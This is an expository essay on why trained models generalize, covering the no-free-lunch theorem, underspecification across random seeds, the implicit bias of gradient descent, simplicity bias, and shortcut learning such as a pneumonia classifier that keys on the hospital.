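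With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m distinct labelled inputs, k^(n−m) functions fit the data. For pictures on a ten-by-ten grid of black and white squares, with two possible labels, 1,000 distinct labelled pictures leave 2^(2¹⁰⁰ − 1000) functions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses this formula to describe a statistician who tries to avoid all prior preferences by considering every function equally likely. After seeing the data, the statistician still considers all the functions that fit equally likely. If the labels are "cow" and "no cow", half of these functions assign "cow" to any given unlabelled photograph, so the statistician has learned nothing about it.

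The *no-free-lunch theorem* applies this count to learning methods. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) summarizes the version for labelled data that David Wolpert proved in 1996: averaged over all yes-or-no problems, every learner is exactly 50% accurate on inputs it has not seen. The small case shows the whole argument. Whatever a learner answers for the two unlabelled inputs, one of the four surviving functions agrees with it on both, two agree on one and one agrees on neither, so the learner averages one correct answer out of two. A learner that reversed every pattern in its data would have the same average.

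The theorem depends on giving all target functions equal weight, and almost all of those functions are noise. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of labels is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. If someone labels 1,000 photographs by coin flips, the probability that any program of 980 bits or fewer can print the labels is at most 2⁻¹⁹, or about one in 524,000. The labels in a real collection of cow photographs have far more structure than coin flips. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) also objects that, after a thousand years of blue skies, the equal-weight assumption makes a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one.

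In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert expresses a learner's performance as an inner product between two lists indexed by the possible target functions. Performance therefore depends on how well the learner matches the targets that actually occur, and Wolpert does not conclude that learning is hopeless. He applies this even to held-out testing: if choosing between algorithms by their results on held-out data works well, that is because some target functions are more common than others. Sterkenburg and colleagues draw the usual lesson that every learning algorithm must have an inductive bias. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a cow classifier to fail, but strong reason to think its success depends on something besides the labels.

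The philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same problem in ordinary reasoning. An object is *grue* if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims predict different colours for emeralds that people first examine after the date. Mentioning a date in its definition is not enough reason to reject grue. If *bleen* means blue when observed before the date and green otherwise, someone who started with grue and bleen would have to mention the date to define green. Similarly, a training set without sand fits the rules "cow" and "cow, except on sand" equally well. People find the first rule more natural, but the photographs contain no evidence for preferring it.

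### When the deciding cases are rare

Counting inputs weights them all equally, but how often they occur also matters. The examples that distinguish two rules may be in the distribution but too rare to have much influence.

Suppose a larger collection of photographs does include cows on sand, one in every 1,000 photographs, and the rules "cow" and "cow, except on sand" disagree only on those photographs. A random training set of 1,000 has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of containing none of them. Designers would need about 3,000 examples for a 95% chance of including at least one. A random test set of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none.

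Even when the data include photographs that the wrong rule misclassifies, they have little effect on the score, because the rule lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points on this distribution. On a test set of 10,000 photographs, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.3 points, so sampling noise can hide the difference. At a seaside farm where half the photographs show cows on sand, the same rule lowers accuracy by 50 points.

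A training loss very close to zero requires the model to fit every training photograph of a cow on sand. But the model can treat those photographs as exceptions and still answer "no cow" for a new photograph of a cow on a beach.

Language models provide some evidence that training determines outputs less fully where data are scarce. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters. The models came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than on rare tokens and content words. After an early period of convergence, the models diverged again, and only the larger ones slowly reconverged. Rare words are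 often also harder to predict from context, so frequency may not account for the whole difference.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks can treat every example as an exception. They replaced each training image's label with a random one, so that the labels had no connection to the images, and then trained standard image classifiers without changing the training settings. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 0.1% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. The table shows the results for networks trained without the usual measures against overfitting.

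| Network and images | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The two CIFAR-10 networks had the same training accuracy but differed by 76 points in test accuracy. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, but the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

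A theorem in the same paper makes this less surprising. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can produce any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For the 50,000 colour images of 28 by 28 pixels that Zhang and colleagues used, that is 102,352 parameters, and their small Inception network had 1.65 million.

Before these results, a common explanation for good test accuracy was that the family of functions was too limited to memorize the training data, either on its own or because of added penalties. But the same family, trained the same way, memorized random labels and generalized from true ones. Penalties and related measures improved test accuracy but weren't essential to it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the reason networks fit training data easily must be different from the reason they succeed on new images.

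A decade later, researchers still dispute the explanation. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the classical bounds as vacuous for modern networks because their capacity is too large. Newer accounts rely on a bias toward simple functions among those that fit the training data, but Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects these kinds of simplicity with good generalization. Learning can also continue after memorization, since networks trained on modular addition can start to generalize long after they have fitted their examples.

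### Equal test scores, different functions

A held-out test exposes memorized random labels, but it cannot distinguish between two models that both predict well on the training distribution and differ elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. They distinguish this from cases where using a wrong rule improves accuracy on the training data. For example, in the images used to train one skin cancer classifier, doctors had marked suspicious lesions with surgical ink, so the most accurate model for those images had to use the ink. If every failure came from data like this, two models from the same procedure would fail in the same way.

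Their simplest illustration is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the rate β at which infected people transmit the disease and the number of days D for which they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data determine only this rate. The pairs β = 0.4, D = 5 and β = 0.3, D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. Starting from a few cases, infections peak at about 15% of the population with the first pair and about 30% with the second. In a simulation, gradient descent's starting value of D determined the forecast, and some forecasts that fitted the early data identically had peaks orders of magnitude apart.

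To look for the same effect in deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained each model repeatedly, changing only choices that should not matter, usually the random seed. They checked that the held-out scores were nearly equal and then ran *stress tests*, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on 300 million images. The stress tests used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, and corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

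| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16% of the standard test images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. On pixelated images, the spread in accuracy between copies was more than twenty times the spread on standard images, and standard accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would do well on corrupted images. Pixelation also lowered the average copy's accuracy by 56 points, far more than the difference between copies. Underspecification explains why the copies differ, but most of the failure was common to all of them and must have another cause.

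In the other case, D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, from five different seeds, then fine-tuned each model 20 times to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences with two possible nouns, one of them a profession, and enough information in the wording to identify the right one. A model that relies on stereotypes will be more likely to connect "she" with a nurse than with a mechanic. The researchers measured how closely each model's associations between gender and profession followed the share of women in each profession in the United States.

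This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. In an earlier comparison of different types of model, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the design. Accuracy on the original task had almost no relation to the correlation (a rank correlation of 0.08), so a model did not need strong stereotypes to be accurate. Models from the same initial training run also tended to resemble each other, so fine-tuning did not erase the differences between those runs.

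Some of the paper's evidence is less clear. The researchers also tested ten copies of a skin-condition classifier and found that accuracy varied more between copies for two skin types than it did overall. According to a statistical test, most of the variation for one of these types came from the small number of test images.

### The same effect in newer models

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit all one million training examples. The first requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second also requires correct nesting, so that no bracket closes before it opens. The training set contained no strings like ")(", which satisfy only the first rule.

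Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings from the training distribution. On 1,000 strings where counting brackets gives a different answer from checking their nesting, most models followed one rule or the other. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the seed and other training settings, but networks with one layer never learned nesting.

A few one-layer networks followed neither rule on the unfamiliar strings. They classified these strings by the first bracket alone, a rule that mislabels half the negative training examples. They were nearly always right on familiar strings, so they were not using that rule there. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-bracket rule was left over from an early stage of training. A model can therefore follow one rule on familiar inputs and another elsewhere, even if the second rule would not fit the training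 data on its own.

Language models trained from different random seeds can train in much the same way and still differ considerably on a later task. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein added 45 training runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Apart from some outliers, training went similarly across seeds. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), Yang and Park fine-tuned two sizes of these models on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then tested whether the models could combine two facts that training had presented only separately. Accuracy ranged across seeds from 21% to 32% for the 160-million-parameter models and from 30% to 54% for the 410-million-parameter models.

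The main experiment in the same paper used 278 small Transformers that differed only in their random seed. They first learned relations between 5,175 cities, such as distances, from text that never gave the coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned them to calculate angles between lines joining four cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test mixed cities from both regions. The models' final losses in the first stage were within 5% of each other, but their test accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 27 models with the lowest first-stage loss, only two were among the 15 best on the test, about as many as if the 27 had been chosen at random.

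Yang and Park also trained two poor models to reproduce the inner activations of one of the best, which raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%. Training them to reproduce its outputs instead left them at about 7%. The poor models therefore differed from the better one in how they computed their answers, as with the cow classifier whose inner layers were unfit for detecting lame cows.

Models with equal scores can also disagree on individual answers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an extreme case from fine-tuned language models, in which two random seeds both led to 60% accuracy but only 20% of the predictions overlapped. On yes-or-no questions, that is the smallest overlap possible at those accuracies. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that, because of variation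 between seeds, researchers need more evidence to claim that one method is better than another.

We lack direct evidence about the largest language models because these comparisons require training the same model many times, which is very expensive. Yang and Park leave open whether the effect persists at that scale. D'Amour and colleagues found it in BiT despite its much larger training set, but BiT is an image classifier, and their paper is from 2020.

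## Which of the functions that fit does gradient descent choose?

Gradient descent regularly arrives at some of the functions that fit the data rather than others, which may be one cause of the failures shared by all of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 copies. In small models, this bias can be calculated exactly.

### The fit with the smallest weights

In the two-feature model, the example (1, 3) with the label 1 and its mirror image put a single condition on w₁, the weight of the intended feature, and w₂, the weight of the incidental one:

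w₁ + 3w₂ = 1

Every pair of weights on this line has zero loss, including the intended pair (1, 0) and the pairs (0.1, 0.3), (0, 1/3) and (−2, 1). Starting from zero weights, gradient descent ends at (0.1, 0.3), the pair with the smallest *norm*. The norm ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w, so ‖w‖² = w₁² + w₂².

The proof works for any linear model trained with the squared error. Write x⁽ⁱ⁾ for the i-th training input. The gradient on one example is the error times the input, so every update adds multiples of training inputs to the weights. Weights that start at zero therefore always have the form

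w = Σᵢ cᵢ x⁽ⁱ⁾

for some numbers cᵢ. Suppose that training converges to weights w with zero loss, and let u be any other weights with zero loss. Both give the same output on every training input, so their difference v = u − w satisfies v · x⁽ⁱ⁾ = 0 for every i. Since w is a sum of multiples of those inputs, v · w = 0 as well, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖u‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖² > ‖w‖²

In the example, the intended weights (1, 0) are the learned weights (0.1, 0.3) plus the difference (0.9, −0.3), which is at right angles to (1, 3). The squared norms are 0.1 for the learned weights, 0.9 for the difference and 1 for the intended weights.

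The loss formula has no term that favors small weights. Zhao shows that adding a penalty proportional to ‖w‖² and shrinking it toward zero leads to the same solution. The starting point matters too, because training never changes the part of w at right angles to the inputs. From (0.6, −0.2), gradient descent ends at (0.7, 0.1), the zero-loss pair closest to that start.

On the line of zero-loss weights, the output for (1, −3) is w₁ − 3w₂ = 2w₁ − 1, so the model gets the sign right only if w₁ is above 0.5. The least-norm weights give −0.8, which has the wrong sign.

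Now change only the units of the incidental feature, so that it is one third of the intended feature instead of three times as large. The training inputs become (1, 1/3) and (−1, −1/3), and gradient descent from zero ends at (0.9, 0.3). When the features disagree, at (1, −1/3), the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which has the right sign. In general, if the incidental feature is s times the intended one, the output when they disagree is

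f(1, −s) = (1 − s²) / (1 + s²)

The feature with the larger numbers determines the model's output. At s = 1, the weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the output is zero. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its value by 100 and could reverse the model's answer, even though the photographs and the feature's meaning stay the same. A designer could rescale the features to favour the intended one, but would first have to work out which one that is.

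### Other parameters, other preferences

The least-norm result depends on how the parameters enter the model. Zhao keeps the same linear equations but writes each weight as the square of a trainable parameter, wⱼ = uⱼ². The possible functions are still linear, but their weights can't be negative. A change in uⱼ affects wⱼ in proportion to uⱼ, so weights near zero hardly move at first and then grow exponentially. As the starting values approach zero, and under technical conditions, training selects the solution with the smallest sum of weights instead of the smallest sum of squared weights. This solution tends to put all the weight on a few features.

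For the original inputs, the smallest sum on the line w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 is at (0, 1/3). If both weights start at 0.001, gradient descent with small steps ends at about (0.007, 0.331). The output then barely depends on the intended feature, and for (1, −3) it is −0.99. With the rescaled inputs, the same method ends near the intended weights, (1, 0).

*Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends this analysis to models in which each weight is a product of any number of parameters, one per layer. Earlier results mostly assumed infinitely small steps. The paper shows that using ordinary steps, including those of SGD, has the same effect as changing the starting point slightly, and that this change vanishes as the steps shrink. The learning rate and the starting values therefore affect which function training returns as well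 as how long it takes.

### Classification and the widest margin

A classifier trained with the logarithmic loss has no best set of weights if some weights classify every training example correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every score w · x, which makes each correct answer more confident and lowers the loss. For example, doubling the score for a correct label from 5 to 10 lowers the loss on that example from 0.0067 to 0.000045. The weights therefore grow without limit during gradient descent, and only their direction can converge.

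Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for a linear classifier this direction is the one with the largest *margin*. With labels 1 and −1, the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example:

margin(w) = minᵢ yᵢ (w · x⁽ⁱ⁾) / ‖w‖

With this loss, an example's contribution to the gradient falls exponentially with its score when scores are large. An example with a score of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20. Late in training, almost all of the gradient therefore comes from the examples nearest the boundary, called *support vectors*, and the weights turn in the direction that moves the boundary away from those examples.

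On the two-feature data, the direction (1, 3) has a margin of 3.16 and the intended direction (1, 0) has a margin of 1, so gradient descent again ends up with weights that give the wrong sign at (1, −3). Changing the starting weights does not help in the long run, because the theorem holds for any starting weights and any sufficiently small step size. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) contrasts this with losses such as the squared error, where the final solution depends on the starting weights.

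Adding one kind of exception to the data, the example (1, −3) with the label 1, changes the direction with the widest margin to (1, 0), however rare such examples are. But training approaches this direction slowly. For almost all datasets, Soudry and colleagues find that the remaining distance shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, while the loss falls like 1/t. If one example in 1,000 is an exception, w₂ settles near 1.15 while w₁ slowly keeps growing. With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ needs about 16 million steps to reach ten times w₂. If designers stop training when the loss looks negligible, the model will still rely noticeably on the incidental feature.

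The result is specific to gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues warn that Adam has a different bias. For example, a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry moves both weights by the same small amount at each step. On the original squared-error problem, the weights move along (1, 1) and reach zero loss at (0.25, 0.25), where the output for (1, −3) is −0.5.

### What carries over to ReLU networks

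Some of the margin theory extends to *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. ReLU networks without added constant terms are homogeneous. *Position* (2026) describes experiments by Lyu and Li on the image collections MNIST and CIFAR, in which a smoothed version of the margin kept growing after the networks had fitted every training example. But this margin is measured relative to the norm of the network's parameters, so a wide one doesn't have to mean a wide margin between kinds of photograph.

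For regression with the squared error, even one ReLU unit causes difficulties. When w · x is negative, the unit outputs zero and its gradient is zero, so that example stops affecting the weights until other examples make w · x positive again. Which examples drop out depends on the path that training takes. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, summarize what theorists know about the resulting choice:

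| Training inputs | Weights that training reaches |
|---|---|
| At right angles to each other | Exactly the least-norm solution |
| Random, with very many dimensions | Close to the least-norm solution, but not equal to it |
| Worst case | No general rule for a single unit, though the distance from the start is at most twice the smallest possible |

The middle row is their own result, for networks with one or two units. With n examples and d independent features of equal spread, the distance from the least-norm solution is proportional to √(n/d). The proof requires d to exceed a large constant times n². CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each image would need more than 2.5 billion numbers, but it has only 3,072. The worst case is also easy to construct. Vardi and Shamir did so in 2021 with three examples in three dimensions. So no theorem of this kind predicts which function an ordinary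 image classifier or language model will learn.

### Evidence that deep networks prefer simple functions

Experiments on larger networks suggest that, among the functions that fit, training tends to produce ones that are simple in some sense. This looser pattern is called *simplicity bias*.

Some of the evidence comes from the order in which networks learn. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which networks learned the low-frequency parts of a target function before the high-frequency parts. A low-frequency function changes slowly as its input changes, while a high-frequency function goes up and down many times over the same range. The paper also cites experiments by Arpit and colleagues (2017) and others, in which networks fitted the coarse structure of the data before memorizing noise.

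The neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a correction on one input changes the output on another, partly explains which function gradient descent finds. Suppose a network trains on ten nearly identical photographs of cows, nine labelled 1 and one mislabelled −1. Suppose also that the kernel stays constant, at 1 between a photograph and itself and 0.98 between any two different ones. With squared error as the loss, the average error over the ten photographs shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 + 9 × 0.98 = 9.82. Differences between their errors shrink at a rate proportional to 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, which is 491 times slower. The outputs therefore all rise to about 0.8, the average label, long before the network learns to treat the mislabelled photograph differently. The network is just as slow to learn a correctly labelled exception, such as the only cow on sand among photographs that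 it treats as nearly identical.

When training continues until the network fits the exceptions, its predictions on other inputs can remain largely unaffected. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe an analysis by Bartlett and colleagues (2021) of linear regression and simplified two-layer networks. The analysis splits the learned function into a smooth part, which makes the useful predictions, and narrow spikes, which fit the noise at the training points and have little effect elsewhere. This helps explain how a network can fit wrong labels and still do well on new photographs.

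In synthetic experiments published in 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues gave networks a simple feature and a more complex one that predicted the labels equally well. The networks relied on the simple feature and ignored the complex one. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) cites this work as evidence that networks may disregard complex features when simple ones suffice.

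A three-parameter model shows one way that this can happen. Let the output be

f(x) = a·x₁ + b·c·x₂

where both features equal the label on every training example. The first feature needs one parameter and the second needs two working together. Start with a = 0 and b = c = 0.1, and take small steps on the squared error. The gradient for b is the error times c·x₂, so b and c grow slowly while they are small. Meanwhile a grows at full speed and removes most of the error. Training ends with a ≈ 0.935 and b·c ≈ 0.065. If the features disagree, as in (1, −1), the output is 0.87, so the model follows the first feature. The second feature was just as informative, but the error that could have taught the model to use it was almost gone by the time b and c had grown.

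### Simple functions take up more of the parameter space

Even before training, random parameters do not produce all functions equally often. Suppose that one unit receives two facts about a photograph, each coded as 1 for yes and −1 for no, and answers "cow" if

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0

There are four possible inputs, so there are 16 possible functions. If b, w₁ and w₂ are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, there is a probability of 1/2 that the largest absolute value exceeds the sum of the other two. In that case, the answer is constant or depends on only one fact. The probabilities are as follows.

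| Kind of function | Number of functions | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 2 | 1/12 |
| Depends on one fact | 4 | 1/12 |
| "And", "or" and their variants | 8 | 1/16 |
| "Exactly one" and "both or neither" | 2 | 0 |

If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 1/16. Suppose x₁ means horns and x₂ means grass, and the training labels are "cow" for horns with or without grass and "no cow" when both are absent. The rules "horns" and "horns or grass" both fit. If someone draws random parameters until they fit the labels, the result is "horns" with probability 4/7, because that rule takes up more of the parameter space than "horns or grass".

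The preference is slight in this toy example. Researchers who study the map from parameters to functions claim it is much stronger in deep networks. Chang and Khanna cite Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019), who offered such a built-in preference as a reason networks that could memorize their data often don't. Sterkenburg and colleagues quote a 2025 paper in which Mingard and colleagues use the preference to explain generalization, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity.

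### Does the bias come from the optimizer or the architecture?

If simple functions occupy most of the parameter space, gradient descent may do little more than find a function that fits. Networks with randomly drawn parameters that happen to fit the training data would then generalize about as well as trained networks, a prediction called the *volume hypothesis*. The alternative is that gradient descent itself favors functions that generalize.

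In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang and colleagues supported the volume hypothesis by finding that networks with randomly drawn weights did well on test data as long as their training loss was low. Teney and colleagues accept this result in *Neural Redshift* (2024) but object to the title, because they think the shape of the loss is not what matters. They could reproduce the result with squared error in place of the logarithmic loss, but not with an architecture they had designed to have no preference for simple functions. They argue that ordinary networks can also represent functions that have low training loss but do badly on test data, and that random draws rarely produce them.

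Chang and Khanna explain the preference by the optimizer's stability near a minimum. Gradient descent returns to a minimum after a small disturbance only if the learning rate is below 2/λ, where λ is the largest curvature of the loss there. In the two-feature model λ is 10, which is why training stopped converging at a learning rate of 0.2. With SGD, stability also depends on whether different examples curve the loss in the same directions. If a network uses one feature for many examples, each batch corrects disturbances for all of them, but if it memorizes each example with a separate unit, a batch corrects disturbances only for the examples it contains.

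Chang and Khanna give a condition under which SGD is certain to diverge from a minimum. For 1,000 examples and the same overall curvature, the learning rate can be up to 1,000 times higher before this condition is met if all the examples share a direction than if none do. They conclude that SGD tends to leave solutions that memorize examples and stay at ones that use features shared across examples. Their mathematics describes small movements around a minimum, so it is less informative about which minimum training reaches first. They checked their results on two-layer networks with synthetic data, where the label is the product of two input bits.

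Direct comparisons between random sampling and gradient descent have given conflicting results. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) describe two sets of experiments. In one, random draws that fitted all the training data generalized poorly. The other, which used a method from molecular physics, supported the volume hypothesis. They noticed that the two had used training sets of different sizes. Drawing networks at random becomes impractical as the training set grows, because a network that guesses 50 yes-or-no labels at random gets them all right about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Pakman and colleagues therefore used a sampling method that estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, and applied it to networks whose weights can take only two values.

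Across several architectures and datasets, gradient learning outperformed random sampling, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. This would reconcile the earlier experiments. It also makes sense, because more examples leave fewer bad functions for either method to choose. But the evidence comes from networks with two-valued weights, and large language models have neither such weights nor small training sets.

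In linear regression, the two explanations can coincide. One way to get a two-feature model that fits is to draw both weights from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keep only draws that satisfy w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. Another is to start gradient descent from an unfiltered draw and train to zero loss. Training changes only the part of w along (1, 3) and leaves the rest random, so both methods produce the same distribution of models. About 34% of these models give the right sign at (1, −3). If the bell curve is much narrower, nearly all models from either method give the wrong sign. The result here depends on the architecture and the spread of the weights, and gradient descent adds no further preference.

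### Simple by which measure?

The zero-loss weights in the two-feature example also show that measures of simplicity can disagree:

| Weights | Features used | Sum of squares | Sum of sizes | Output for (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| (0, 1/3) | 1 | 0.111 | 0.333 | −1 |

The least-norm weights have the smallest sum of squares but use the most features. The purely incidental weights have the smallest sum of absolute values. The intended weights are among the simplest only if simplicity is measured by the number of features used, and by that measure they tie with the purely incidental weights.

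For deep networks, measures based on parameters have the additional problem that different parameters can produce the same function. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore measure the function directly. They take two inputs from the data, move along the straight line between them and fit a polynomial to the network's outputs on the way. With coefficients cₖ for the polynomial terms of degree k, the *effective degree* is

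ED = Σₖ k · |cₖ|

averaged over many pairs of inputs. It is low when the output changes almost in a straight line and high when it oscillates.

In ResNet18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 in 27 configurations, with three random seeds each, effective degree tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better than common measures of how sharply curved the loss is. The norm of the parameters correlated with the gap in the wrong direction, since models with larger norms tended to have smaller gaps. The norm that describes the choice exactly in linear regression was therefore a poor guide here. Adding effective degree to the loss as a penalty also improved generalization in image and text classification, which is stronger evidence than the correlation alone.

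But effective degree only uses outputs between data points. On the line from (−1, −3) to (1, 3), all three models in the table give the same outputs, which rise linearly from −1 to 1, so they have the same effective degree. The measure can help predict accuracy on the training distribution even when it doesn't distinguish the intended rule from an incidental one.

### Is a simple function more likely to be right?

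Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that explaining deep learning's success requires no special theory. As Sterkenburg and colleagues present his view, good generalization after a perfect fit to the training data requires a flexible family of functions, a loss that penalizes any misfit, and a preference for simple functions among those that fit.

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that networks may have a preference for simple functions but deny that it explains why they predict well. The classical guarantee applies to any low-capacity class of functions, however complicated the individual functions are. Simple functions can also form a class with infinite capacity, as the curves sin(αx) do with only one adjustable number, α. Wilson's argument requires the individual functions to be simple, but how simple a function looks depends on the language used to describe it. Calling a preference "Occam's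 razor" does not show that the preferred functions are more accurate.

The closest thing to a counterexample is a family of theorems that bound a trained network's error by how far one can compress the network. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) obtained informative bounds this way for real networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under a scheme chosen beforehand, so the bounds rely on an assumption about the data. They seem right, but they thereby concede that the theorems do connect compression with accuracy when the assumption holds. The remaining disagreement is mostly about why real data suit the networks that people use.

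One answer is that the world is simple, which Sterkenburg and colleagues find too sweeping to explain much. Another is that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. A more limited answer relies on the structure of one kind of data at a time. Batterman and Woodward (2025), for example, argue that natural images have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to find. Teney and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tabular data.

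All of these explanations concern new inputs from the training distribution. If the incidental feature is always three times the intended one in that distribution, the weights (0.1, 0.3) give the right answer on every such input. Even a complete explanation of that accuracy would give no reason to expect the right answer at (1, −3), which does not fit that pattern.

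## Why do models rely on shortcuts, and does more data stop them?

The weights (0.1, 0.3) in the two-feature model are a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the training distribution but fails where the intended concept would still work. A model can learn a shortcut only if one exists in the training data, and whether it does also depends on the training method's inductive bias. More data can remove a shortcut, but it can also increase how much a shortcut lowers the training loss.

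### Stars, moons and four groups of rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four nested groups by the tests the rules pass. They illustrate the scheme with the small task of telling pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. The table gives an example for each group.

| Rules | Example |
|---|---|
| All possible rules | Answer "star" if the picture contains a white pixel |
| Those that fit the training set | Look up the picture among the training examples, and guess if it isn't there |
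| Those that also pass a test from the same distribution | Answer by the position of the object |
| Those that also work as intended on other data | Answer by the shape of the object |

In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A standard three-layer network learned to tell them apart by position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when position no longer predicted the shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Randomizing position exposes the first shortcut and randomizing size exposes the second, so a network that passes one out-of-distribution test may still rely on another shortcut.

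The network used position rather than shape partly because of its architecture. It was *fully connected*, so it had a separate weight for every pixel. The pixels that light up directly reveal the position, but a star in one corner shares no pixels with a star in another, so the network would have to learn the shape again for each place. A *convolutional* network applies the same small filters across the whole image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would prevent it from using position here.

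A model can also take a shortcut by treating part of a concept as the whole. Standard image classifiers rely heavily on texture. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, which such classifiers label as an elephant. The skin is evidence for an elephant, but the classifiers largely ignore the overall shape, which is evidence for a cat.

### A pneumonia classifier that recognized the hospital

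In a well-known early case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored their classifiers by *AUC*, the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

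In the Mount Sinai collection, 34.2% of images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in the NIH collection. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861.

A network trained on both collections reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score is higher because it includes comparisons between images from different hospitals, where knowing the hospital helps. On images from Indiana, which supplied no training images, the AUC was 0.815.

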